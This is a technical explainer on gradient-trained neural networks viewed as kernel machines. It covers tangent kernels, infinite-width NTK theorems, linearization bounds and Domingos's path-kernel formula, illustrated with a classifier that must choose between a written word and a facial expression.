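# Gradient-trained neural networks as kernel machines, and the similarity by which they extend concepts

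## Kernel machines and extending a concept by similarity

A kernel machine is a program that labels a new case by comparing it with cases whose labels it already has. It uses a formula, called the kernel, for how similar any two cases are, and its answer is a weighted sum of the new case's similarities to the old ones. Since 2018, mathematicians have proved several theorems that connect kernel machines to neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training, and afterwards it runs without the training examples. The theorems nevertheless describe a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method, as comparing each new input with its training examples, using a measure of similarity that comes from the network itself. In *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, Morel (2026) treats the whole problem of generalization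 as the question of how a trained network relates an unseen input to its training inputs.

The question is hardest when a network has learned a concept from labelled examples and is then given an unusual case. The company Aligned AI built a collection of photographs, HappyFaces, that isolates this difficulty. In the labelled part, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. A classifier trained on these photographs is then shown an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. The correct label is "sad" if the concept is the expression and "happy" if it is the word, and both readings fit every training photograph. Aligned AI suspects that an ordinary network would classify by the word because it is more prominent than the expression.

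More labels of the same kind would not single out one function. Belkin (2021) points out in *Fit without fear* that when many functions fit the training data equally well, the data alone cannot explain why a method arrives at a particular one. Something in the method determines which function is learned, and therefore the concept's extension, meaning the labels the trained network gives to cases outside its training examples. Prediction on inputs unlike the training data is extrapolation, which differs from prediction on new samples from the same source and is usually harder.

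### Gradient descent and gradient flow

A network's adjustable numbers are its parameters. Write θ for the whole list of them and f(x) for the network's output on an input x. For a yes-or-no concept, a positive output can count as yes and a negative one as no. The training examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its label, here +1 or −1. The loss L(θ) is a single number for how badly the outputs miss the labels, for instance the average of the squared errors (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists, parameter by parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, computes the gradient afresh, and repeats:

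θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Gradient flow is the limit of this procedure as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters then follow a smooth curve with velocity dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Actual training takes finite steps, but theorists use gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly. They then check that the finite steps do not stray too far from the curve, as Sutherland (2024) explains in the course notes *Neural Tangent Kernels*.

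### Kernels and kernel regression

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number for their similarity. It has to be symmetric, so that K(x, x′) = K(x′, x). It also has to be positive semi-definite: for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. This second condition looks arbitrary but has a simple meaning. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, show that the functions meeting both conditions are exactly those of the form

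K(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

Here the feature map Φ turns each input into a possibly infinite list of numbers, called its features. The dot product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing features and how heavily to weight each one.

A standard example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. It would be a poor measure of similarity between pictures if applied to raw pixels. A shift or rotation barely noticeable to a person can change the pixel-by-pixel distance a great deal, as Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) note in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*.

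A kernel machine is a predictor of the form f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, where the sum runs over the training examples and neither the weights aᵢ nor the constant b depends on x. Hofmann and colleagues start with a simple one, which assigns a new case to the positive or negative class, whichever has the closer average in feature space. If the two averages are equally far from the origin, this rule chooses the class whose examples are, on average, more similar to the new case.

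Kernel regression chooses the weights so that f reproduces every training label. Set b = 0 and require f(xⱼ) = yⱼ at each of the n training inputs. This gives n linear equations in the n unknown weights, or Ka = y in matrix form, where K is now the n-by-n table of similarities among the training examples. The table is invertible for distinct inputs whenever the kernel is strictly positive definite, meaning that the sum in the definition reaches zero only if every cᵢ is zero. Then a = K⁻¹y, and

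f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where k(x) lists the similarities of the new input to each training example.

Of the infinitely many functions that fit the same labels, the kernel machine is the one with the shortest weight vector in feature space. Each candidate has the form f(x) = w · Φ(x), where w is a list of feature weights. Any w is the sum of two parts, one a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors and the other perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part makes w longer without changing any training output. The shortest w that fits the labels therefore has no perpendicular part, so w = Σ aᵢΦ(xᵢ), which gives the kernel machine again. Belkin describes this as picking the smoothest function that fits the data, where the kernel defines "smooth".

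Fitting wrong labels exactly need not ruin a kernel machine's predictions. In experiments that Belkin reports, kernel machines fitted their training labels perfectly even when up to 80% of them had been replaced at random, and with one common kernel they still came very close to the lowest achievable error on new data. But the new data came from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't show how these machines handle unusual inputs such as the odd face.

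### A worked example

Take just two training photographs. In x₁ a smiling face carries the word HAPPY, and the label is +1. In x₂ an unsmiling face carries the word SAD, and the label is −1. Each photograph has similarity 1 to itself, and the two have similarity 0.2 to each other. The table K then has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), each divided by 0.96, and the weights come to

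a = K⁻¹y = (1.25, −1.25)

Now suppose the unsmiling face marked HAPPY has a similarity of 0.6 to the first photograph and 0.3 to the second. The prediction is 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375, which is positive, so the verdict is "happy". With a kernel that swaps these similarities, the prediction is −0.375 and the verdict is "sad". The labels are the same in both calculations and both kernels fit the training photographs perfectly, so the difference in verdict comes only from the kernel.

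It helps to see where such numbers might come from. Imagine a kernel that adds up four contributions:

- 0.45 for any two photographs of faces;
- 0.20 for the word, added if the words match and subtracted if they differ;
- 0.05 for the expression, added or subtracted in the same way;
- 0.30 for details peculiar to one photograph, which contribute only when the kernel compares that photograph with itself.

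The training photographs differ in both word and expression, so their similarity is 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.2. The odd face shares its word with the first photograph, giving a similarity of 0.45 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.6, and its expression with the second, giving 0.45 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.3. Exchanging the weights for word and expression swaps these two similarities. The philosopher Nelson Goodman complained that similarity is empty until someone specifies the respects that count. Here, the weights 0.20 and 0.05 specify how much word and expression count.

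With two oppositely labelled examples whose similarity to each other is s, the general formula shrinks to

f(x) = (K(x, x₁) − K(x, x₂)) / (1 − s)

The sign depends only on which example the new case resembles more, while s affects the strength of the answer. The formula multiplies the difference in similarity by 1.25 at s = 0.2 and by 5 at s = 0.8, because giving opposite labels to two very similar cases requires large weights. A case equally similar to both examples, or similar to neither, gets 0, so the formula assigns it neither label.

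### The tangent kernel

In this example the kernel came from outside. A network has no such formula written into it, but gradient descent produces one. Consider the gradient of the output instead of the loss: ∇f(x) lists how fast the output on x rises as each parameter rises. The tangent kernel is the dot product of these lists at two inputs,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

for the parameters the network has at a given moment. Being a dot product of features, it is automatically symmetric and positive semi-definite, and ∇f is its feature map.

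To see why this deserves the name of similarity, take one small training step on a single example x′ with label y′ and loss ½(f(x′) − y′)². The gradient of that loss is (f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), so the step moves the parameters by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). The output at any other input x then shifts by approximately the dot product of ∇f(x) with this movement:

change in f(x) ≈ −η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′)

If the output at x′ was too low, the gradient step raises it and also changes the output at x in proportion to the tangent kernel K(x, x′). The output at x stays the same to first order if the kernel is zero, and falls if it is negative. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) makes the same point about whole datasets: errors are measured only at the training inputs, and the kernel determines how correcting them changes the outputs at other inputs.

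Charpiat and colleagues arrived at this measure after training a network that became far more accurate than its training data. The network learned to align maps of buildings with satellite images, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error had dropped from 18 pixels to 3.5. Their explanation is that a network cannot adjust its answers to similar inputs separately, so it averages over the errors in those inputs' labels. This led them to ask which inputs are similar for the network. They could not tell by comparing outputs, because a network can give two inputs the same output for different reasons.

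Their answer was the gradient dot product, along with a normalized version, divided by the lengths of the two gradients, that always lies between −1 and 1. They prove that if the normalized score is 1, the network gives both inputs the same output, provided its last layer is of an ordinary kind. They also show that in a network where no two connections share a parameter, the tangent kernel is a sum over internal units. Each unit contributes the product of its activity on the two inputs, weighted by how strongly the neurons it feeds affect the output in each case. Two photographs are therefore similar if they activate the same units and those units affect the output in the same way. The network's output for the odd face depends on whether those units respond to words or to mouths.

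For training on n examples at once, with the average squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

df(x)/dt = −(2/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K_t(x, xᵢ)

K_t has the subscript t because the gradients depend on the parameters, which change during training. If K_t stayed constant, this would be the equation for kernel regression by gradient flow, as Sutherland shows. A network whose output started at zero everywhere would then converge to k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, as long as the table K was invertible.

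### A fixed similarity or a learned one

That "if" separates two claims that are easily confused. One is that networks use a fixed similarity, because the architecture and starting parameters determine the tangent kernel and training only finds the weights. The other is that networks use a learned similarity, because training changes the tangent kernel, so the examples affect what counts as similar.

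A very small network shows how the second can happen. Describe each photograph by two numbers, x = (word, expression), each +1 or −1, so that the smiling HAPPY photograph is (1, 1) and the odd face is (1, −1). A linear predictor f(x) = w · x has gradient x whatever its parameters are, so its tangent kernel is x · x′ for ever. Add one more parameter v, so that f(x) = v(w · x), and the tangent kernel becomes

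K(x, x′) = (w · x)(w · x′) + v²(x · x′)

which depends on w and v. With v = 1 and w = (0, 0), the odd face has similarity 0 to the smiling HAPPY photograph. With w = (1, 0), which attends only to the word, the similarity is 1. With w = (0, 1), which attends only to the expression, it is −1. Training moves w, and the similarity moves with it.

Theorems support both claims, under different conditions. Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, given a particular scaling of the parameters. Real networks have finite width, and Guo, He and Morel call fixed-kernel descriptions of them incomplete in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), because the kernel may change during training and depend on the data. Sutherland notes that in some settings the approximation breaks down almost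 immediately, which can be checked by comparing the kernel at the start of training with the kernel a hundred steps later. Pedro Domingos's formula in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) covers networks of any width by adding up the tangent kernel over the whole of training. It holds whether or not the kernel changes, so it can't be used to decide between the two claims.

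The difference matters a good deal for the unsmiling face marked HAPPY. With a fixed similarity, how much the word counts relative to the expression in the kernel is set before the network trains on any labels, and further examples change the weights aᵢ but not the kernel. With a learned similarity, the training photographs help to set how much each counts, even though none of them shows the word and the expression in conflict.

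## What is proved for very wide networks: a fixed similarity

The similarity measure of a very wide network does not depend on the training labels. In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a randomly initialized network grow wider, its tangent kernel approaches a definite function, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of its random starting parameters. They also proved that this function then stays the same throughout training.

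The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function σ to the result. The most common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

### From the chain rule to a fixed kernel

The previous section's equation for the output under gradient flow follows from the chain rule: the output on x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt, and dθ/dt is minus the sum of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ), each multiplied by the error on its example. With half the sum of the squared errors as the loss, which affects only the unit of time, the equation reads

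df(x)/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K_t(x, xᵢ)

It holds exactly for a network of any size, but it is hard to solve while K_t changes.

Width removes the difficulty, and a network with one hidden layer of m units is enough to show how:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x)

Unit j has a list of input weights wⱼ and one output weight vⱼ. All the weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 1/√m is the NTK scaling, and a deeper network has such a factor in every layer.

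The derivative of the output with respect to vⱼ is σ(wⱼ · x)/√m. With respect to wⱼ it is vⱼσ′(wⱼ · x)x/√m, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Multiplying these derivatives for two inputs and adding up gives the tangent kernel, as Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, show:

K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ [σ(wⱼ · x)σ(wⱼ · x′) + vⱼ²σ′(wⱼ · x)σ′(wⱼ · x′)(x · x′)]

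At the start of training, this is an average over m independent random units, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as m grows, just as the share of heads approaches one half over many coin tosses. Two very wide networks with different random starts therefore have almost the same kernel.

Jacot and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time. To get the kernel for a network with one more layer, they multiply the old kernel by a measure of how well the new units' slopes agree on the two inputs, then add the similarity of those units' activities. The product comes from training the lower layers, and the added term comes from training the last layer.

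### Why the output moves while the units barely do

A very wide network can learn while its kernel stays fixed because small movements in its many parameters add up to change the output.

Suppose the hidden layer has 10,000 units, so that 1/√m is 0.01. The output's derivative with respect to a typical weight is then about 0.01, and training moves that weight by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 units change the output by about 1, enough to correct a wrong label. These changes add up because gradient descent moves every weight in a direction that reduces the same errors. Before training, the units' contributions to the output have random signs and mostly cancel, so 10,000 terms of about 0.01 give a starting output of around 1, not 100.

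The kernel is an average over units, so the changes do not accumulate in this way. If each unit's term changes by about one per cent, the average can't change by much more than that. With 1,000,000 units, the change would be about a tenth of a per cent. Jacot and colleagues prove that the change in the kernel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m.

In the infinite-width limit, the lower layers contribute to learning, yet the activity of each hidden unit stays where the random initialization put it. This is counterintuitive, because people usually suppose that hidden units learn useful representations of the data.

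### The trained network as kernel regression

Once K is constant, the equation for the output is linear and has an exact solution. Write e(t) for the list of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the training examples at time t, and K for the table of similarities among those examples. Then de/dt = −Ke, so e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0). If K is invertible, every training error goes to zero. Putting these shrinking errors into the equation for a new input x and adding up the changes over all time gives

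f_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X)]

Here k(x) again lists the similarities of x to the training examples, f₀ is the network's random function before training, and f₀(X) lists its values on the training inputs.

The first term is kernel regression as defined in the previous section. The bracket is the initial function f₀(x) minus the value that kernel regression would predict for it from f₀'s values at the training inputs. It is zero at every training input, so it doesn't affect the fit to the training data, but it is generally not zero elsewhere. Across random initializations it is normally distributed with mean zero, so the average of many wide networks is the kernel machine, and a single network deviates from it by a random amount.

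There are simple ways to get rid of the remnant. Cagnetta and colleagues start with two identical copies of a network and use the difference of their outputs, which is zero everywhere before training. Sutherland mentions another option, multiplying the output by a small number.

### What a two-layer ReLU network counts as similar

The limiting kernel has a short formula for the network with one hidden layer, ReLU units and no biases (constants added to a unit's weighted sum). Let x and x′ have length 1, let α be the angle between them in radians, and let u = cos α.

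A ReLU has slope 1 when its unit is active and 0 when it is not. The input weights therefore contribute u times the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs, which is (π − α)/(2π). The output weights contribute the average product of a unit's activities on the two inputs. That average is [√(1 − u²) + u(π − α)]/(2π), according to a formula in Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. Adding the two gives

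K = [√(1 − u²) + 2u(π − α)] / (2π)

| Angle | Cosine u | From output weights | From input weights | Similarity K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 26° | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two inputs are similar if they point in nearly the same direction, that is, if their entries are in nearly the same proportions. No entry has a special role. Inputs at right angles still have a similarity of 0.16, because a quarter of the units are active on both. Opposite inputs have a similarity of 0, whereas a linear predictor would give them −1. No unit is active on both, so training on one does not change the output on the other.

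Near 0° the similarity falls in proportion to the angle, whereas the Gaussian kernel falls with the square of the distance and so is flatter at the top. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) traces the difference to the input weights. Turning an input slightly switches some units on or off, and each switch removes a whole term from the sum. The kernel can therefore separate close inputs more easily than one from training only the output weights, but the functions it favours are less smooth.

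The previous section described each photograph by two numbers, one for the word and one for the expression. The training photographs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unsmiling face marked HAPPY is (1, −1). This face is at right angles to both training photographs, so after the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the formula gives it a similarity of 0.16 to each, and kernel regression does not assign it to either class.

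Now suppose the word takes up more of the picture, so it is encoded as ±2 while the expression stays at ±1. Before rescaling, the photographs are (2, 1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1). The odd face now has cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 with the two training photographs, and similarities of 0.55 and −0.05. The training photographs have similarity 0 to each other, so the prediction is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60, and the verdict is "happy". If the expression were ±2 and the word ±1, the prediction would be −0.60 and the verdict "sad". In this regime, the verdict depends on the relative size of the two entries, which is chosen by whoever encodes the photographs.

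The result still depends partly on the random initialization. In the version where the word is larger, the remnant of the initial function has a standard deviation of about 0.53 at the odd face. About 13% of infinitely wide networks would therefore classify that face as "sad", although all of them have the same kernel and fit both training photographs perfectly.

### Why some distinctions come before others

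The solution e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0) also gives the speed of learning. An eigenvector of the table K is a list of numbers, one per training example, that K multiplies by a single constant λ, called its eigenvalue. If the training errors form an eigenvector, the equation de/dt = −Ke becomes de/dt = −λe, and the errors shrink as exp(−λt). Any other list of errors is a sum of eigenvectors, each of which shrinks at the rate set by its eigenvalue.

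When two training examples have similarity s, one eigenvector is (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + s, and represents an error that the examples share. The other is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − s, and represents a difference between their errors. At s = 0.8, a shared error falls to one per cent of its starting size by time 2.6, while a difference takes until time 23. A step that raises the output on one example also raises it on the other, which helps when both outputs are too low but hinders when they need to move apart. The network is therefore slow to learn to distinguish examples that are similar under its kernel.

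Jacot and colleagues calculated the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network with layers 10,000 units wide. The eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the images, so such a network corrects an error common to all the digits about 42 times as fast as any error that distinguishes between them. The team then trained networks towards a target that differed from their initial function only along the second eigenvector. In theory the function should move to this target in a straight line, and it came closer to doing so in wider networks.

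For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Bietti and Mairal work out the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel. The eigenvectors are functions called spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sine waves on a sphere. Each has a degree k, and functions of higher degree oscillate faster. At high degrees the eigenvalues shrink like k⁻ᵖ, where p is the number of input coordinates. With ten coordinates, doubling the degree divides the eigenvalue by about a thousand. The network therefore learns gradual distinctions early in training and intricate ones very late. Jacot and colleagues give this difference in speed as a reason for stopping training early, since noise in the labels tends to lie along the directions the network learns slowly.

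Bietti and Mairal find that, without biases, the eigenvalues are exactly zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards. This is because the ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so in a two-layer network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is always a linear function of x, however the network is trained. Adding biases can make these eigenvalues nonzero.

Differences in learning speed cannot separate the word from the expression, however, because both follow the same pattern on the two training photographs, +1 and then −1, and so belong to the same eigenvector. If the network's output starts at zero, its prediction for the odd face at time t is the final prediction multiplied by 1 − exp(−(1 − s)t). This factor grows from 0 towards 1, so the prediction keeps the same sign throughout training, and stopping early only makes it smaller in magnitude.

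### How architecture shapes the kernel

In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives every output of the layer below. Cagnetta and colleagues explain why such a network can use only the dot products between inputs. If the starting weights are normally distributed, rotating all the training and new inputs together doesn't change the network's predictions, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of those weights. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way is one such rotation, so a fully connected network learns from photographs scrambled this way exactly as well as from intact ones.

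They illustrate this limitation with a small task. Each input has d entries, all zero except for a single +1 or −1 at a random position, and the label is the sign of that entry. If the training set has fewer than d/2 examples, a new input has its nonzero entry at an unseen position more than half the time. Such an input is at right angles to every training input, whichever sign its entry has. The network therefore has to give the same answer for both signs, and can do no better than guess on these inputs.

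A convolutional network needs only a constant number of examples for this task, however large d is. It applies the same small set of weights, a filter, to every patch of the input, so whatever it learns about a +1 in one place applies everywhere.

The kernel of a convolutional network reflects this sharing. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate it exactly. For two images, the method keeps a table of similarities between every position in one and every position in the other, which has about a million entries if the images are 32 by 32 pixels. It updates the table layer by layer, using the same two ingredients as in a fully connected network, and also adds up the entries for neighbouring positions, since a filter covers a whole patch. The paper's best kernel of this kind correctly classified 77% of the test photographs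 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes.

The network's last step strongly affects which images count as similar. If the final layer has separate weights for each position, the kernel adds up only the entries for matching positions. If the network first averages its features over the whole image (global average pooling), the kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other. For example, a fully connected network gives two black images with one white pixel each, in different places, the same similarity as any two inputs at right angles, however close together the pixels are. With global average pooling, each image is as similar to the other as to itself, apart from edge effects, because both contain the same patches.

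Bietti and Mairal prove a more general result for convolutional ReLU networks. Shifting or slightly distorting an image changes its features in the kernel by a limited amount. The limit for shifts gets smaller as the network averages over larger regions. For distortions that stretch or bend the image, the limit grows with the square root of the amount of stretching when that amount is small, so slight distortions can change the features more than they would with a smoother kernel. The proof assumes that the network first blurs the image a little and that its patches are not too large compared with the regions it averages over.

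With pooling, the word HAPPY therefore counts as nearly the same feature wherever it appears on the photograph, and so does a smile. Nothing in the architecture or the theorem implies that one should weigh more than the other.

### Linearization, and what holds at finite width

No real network is infinitely wide, so the practical question is how close a finite one comes. One way to answer it is to compare the network with its linearization around the starting parameters θ₀:

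f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

The linearized network is a first-order approximation to the network in its parameters θ, taken at their starting values. It is linear in θ but usually not in x. Its tangent kernel is constant because the gradients ∇f₀ are fixed at the starting parameters. Training it with squared loss gives kernel regression plus what remains of the initial function. The regression uses the finite network's own starting kernel instead of the infinite-width limit.

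Sutherland shows that a two-layer network with smooth units and fixed output weights of +1 or −1 differs from its linearization by at most a constant times D²/√m, where D is the total distance the input weights have moved. In the earlier example, 10,000 lists of weights each moved by about 0.01, so D is about 1. Wider networks have more weights, but each moves less, so D stays about the same while √m grows, and the difference shrinks toward zero.

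Lee and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training for networks of any fixed depth. If the hidden layers all have width n, the network's output stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearization, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The tangent kernel also changes by at most order 1/√n. Their result covers gradient descent with finite steps too, provided the learning rate η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel table. The learning rate must be limited because each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ exceeds 2, that error changes sign and grows with each step.

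Arora and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, the fully trained finite network and kernel regression with the infinite-width NTK differ by at most ε at any one new input of length 1, with probability at least 1 − δ. The required width is a polynomial in the depth, the number of training examples and 1/λ_min, among other quantities. Training examples that are nearly indistinguishable under the kernel make λ_min small, so the network must be wider. The theorem also requires multiplying the network's output by a small constant, which nearly removes what is left of the initial function after training.

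The three theorems rest on different assumptions:

| | Jacot and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Layers become infinite one after another | Equal and finite, above a polynomial bound | Equal, with an error of order 1/√n as n grows |
| Scaling | NTK scaling | NTK scaling, with a reduced output | NTK scaling, or ordinary scaling with a learning rate proportional to 1/n |
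| Activation function | Twice differentiable, with bounded second derivative | ReLU | Slope changes at a bounded rate, which rules out the ReLU |
| Steps | Infinitely small | Infinitely small | Finite but below the limit, or infinitely small |
| Training time | Finite | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Loss | Squared, for the regression formula | Squared | Squared |

All three also use the whole training set at every step, whereas practitioners usually use small random batches. Arora and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also need λ_min to be greater than zero. Jacot and colleagues prove that this holds when the inputs are distinct and have length 1, the network has biases and at least one hidden layer, and the activation function is not a polynomial.

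The width these proofs require grows quickly with depth. For the kernel of a ReLU network with L hidden layers to start within (L + 1)ε of its limit, Arora and colleagues require a width of order L⁶/ε⁴, times a logarithm. For three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, that is more than seven million units per layer, before counting the logarithm and an unspecified constant. Doubling the depth of an already deep network while keeping the total error the same requires about a thousand times the width under this bound. These widths are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, networks with layers about a thousand to two thousand units wide stayed close to their linearizations, though the gap grew with the number of training examples.

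The scaling is essential too. Sutherland notes that with other scalings the kernel does not stay constant, however wide the network becomes. Squared loss matters because the outputs can stop changing once they reach their targets. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a correct answer becomes more confident. Lee and colleagues found that some outputs then grow without limit, and that the gap between the network and its linearization can become much larger late in training.

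Other work calculates how finite-width networks differ from the infinite-width limit. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the corrections to the kernel prediction as depending on the widths of the layers and the depth of the network. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, use a technique from particle physics to calculate the leading corrections to the kernel. Their results match the statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

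The equation for how the kernel changes has the same form as the equation for the output. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) derives it by applying the chain rule once more:

dK_t(x, x′)/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) O_t(x, x′, xᵢ)

O_t is another kernel, which takes three inputs and changes according to a kernel that takes four. In the infinite-width limit, O_t vanishes, so the similarity of x and x′ stays fixed. At finite width, O_t is generally not zero, so the labels yᵢ help determine how similar two inputs become.

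## What is proved for every network: the path-kernel formula

The formula in Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* applies to any architecture, provided that the output and the loss are differentiable and training follows gradient flow. Unlike the results for very wide networks, it does not require the tangent kernel to stay constant.

Domingos concluded that deep networks are kernel machines, and that they probably don't discover new representations of their data. The path-kernel formula is correct and takes only a few lines to prove, but the conclusions are harder to defend.

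### The derivation

Let the loss be a sum over the training examples, L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is any differentiable measure of error. Let ℓᵢ′(t) be the slope of ℓ with respect to the output on example i at time t. If ℓ is half the squared error, this slope is f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which is negative when the output is too low.

The chain rule then gives the same equation for the output as in the previous section, with this slope in place of the error:

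df(x)/dt = −Σ ℓᵢ′(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)

Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

Here the errors and the similarities are still mixed together inside the integral. To separate them, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel added up over training,

K_path(x, x′) = ∫ K_t(x, x′) dt

and then multiplies and divides each term of the sum by K_path(x, xᵢ). The result is

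f_T(x) = b(x) + Σ aᵢ(x) K_path(x, xᵢ)

with b(x) = f₀(x) and

aᵢ(x) = −∫ ℓᵢ′(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

The path kernel is symmetric and positive semi-definite, because a sum of kernels is a kernel. The coefficient aᵢ(x) is an average of −ℓᵢ′ over training, weighted by the similarity of x and xᵢ at each moment.

### Coefficients that depend on the query

In a kernel machine, the weights aᵢ and the constant b are the same for every input. Here both depend on the query x, the input for which we want the network's output. Domingos acknowledges this difference in a remark after the proof, but it matters more than he suggests.

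Suppose there is one training example. During the first unit of time the output on it is too low by 1, and during the second it is too low by 0.1. Three queries have different histories of similarity to the example:

| Query | K_t in the first unit | K_t in the second unit | Path kernel | Change in output | Coefficient a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
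| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 | undefined |

A and B are equally similar to the example under the path kernel, but training moves the output on A ten times as far as the output on B. C has a path-kernel similarity of zero, and the output on C still moves by 0.9. The path kernel alone therefore can't determine how a training example affects a query, because the effect also depends on when during training the two were similar.

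Any function can be written in the form of the equation if the coefficients may depend on x. For any function g, any kernel K that is never zero, and n training examples, setting aᵢ(x) = g(x)/(nK(x, xᵢ)) makes the sum of aᵢ(x)K(x, xᵢ) equal to g(x). The theorem is therefore informative only because it gives a particular expression for aᵢ(x).

Domingos notes that the loss slopes can instead go inside the kernel, as ∫ ℓᵢ′(t)K_t(x, xᵢ) dt, which makes every coefficient −1. But the resulting function is no longer symmetric, because it includes the loss slope for xᵢ but not for x. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to a similar formula by Chen and colleagues, which uses the size of the slope.

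For a linear model the difficulty disappears. If f(x) = w · x, the tangent kernel is x · x′ throughout, so it comes out of the integral and

aᵢ = −(1/T) ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) dt

which is the same for every query. The offset is w₀ · x, where w₀ is the starting value of w, and it vanishes if the weights start at zero. This is a true kernel machine. The same argument works for an infinitely wide network, apart from its random initial function, and also for any network whose tangent kernel merely grows or shrinks by a common factor for all pairs of inputs.

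The linear case also shows that the size of the path kernel has little meaning by itself. The kernel equals T(x · x′), so it keeps growing if training continues after the errors have vanished, while the coefficients shrink as 1/T.

Domingos extends his result to every convex learning problem, whatever the training method, arguing that the solution is unique and so gradient descent must find it too. This argument needs a strictly convex loss. Linear regression with more parameters than examples, for instance, is convex but has infinitely many solutions. He leaves the question open for nonconvex models trained without gradients.

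### Domingos's best reply

In the same remark, Domingos correctly points out that the query enters the learned part of the function only through kernels. This is the strongest argument for his interpretation. The coefficient aᵢ(x) depends on x only through the values of K_t(x, xᵢ) at different times. If two queries have the same tangent kernel values with every training example at every moment of training, their outputs change by the same amount.

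Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the query-dependent coefficients hard to interpret and recommend stopping one step earlier in the proof. At any moment in training, the rate of change of the output is −Σ ℓᵢ′(t)K_t(x, xᵢ). This is exactly a kernel machine, with coefficients that do not depend on x and no offset. A trained network is therefore its initial function plus a long series of kernel machines, each with its own kernel.

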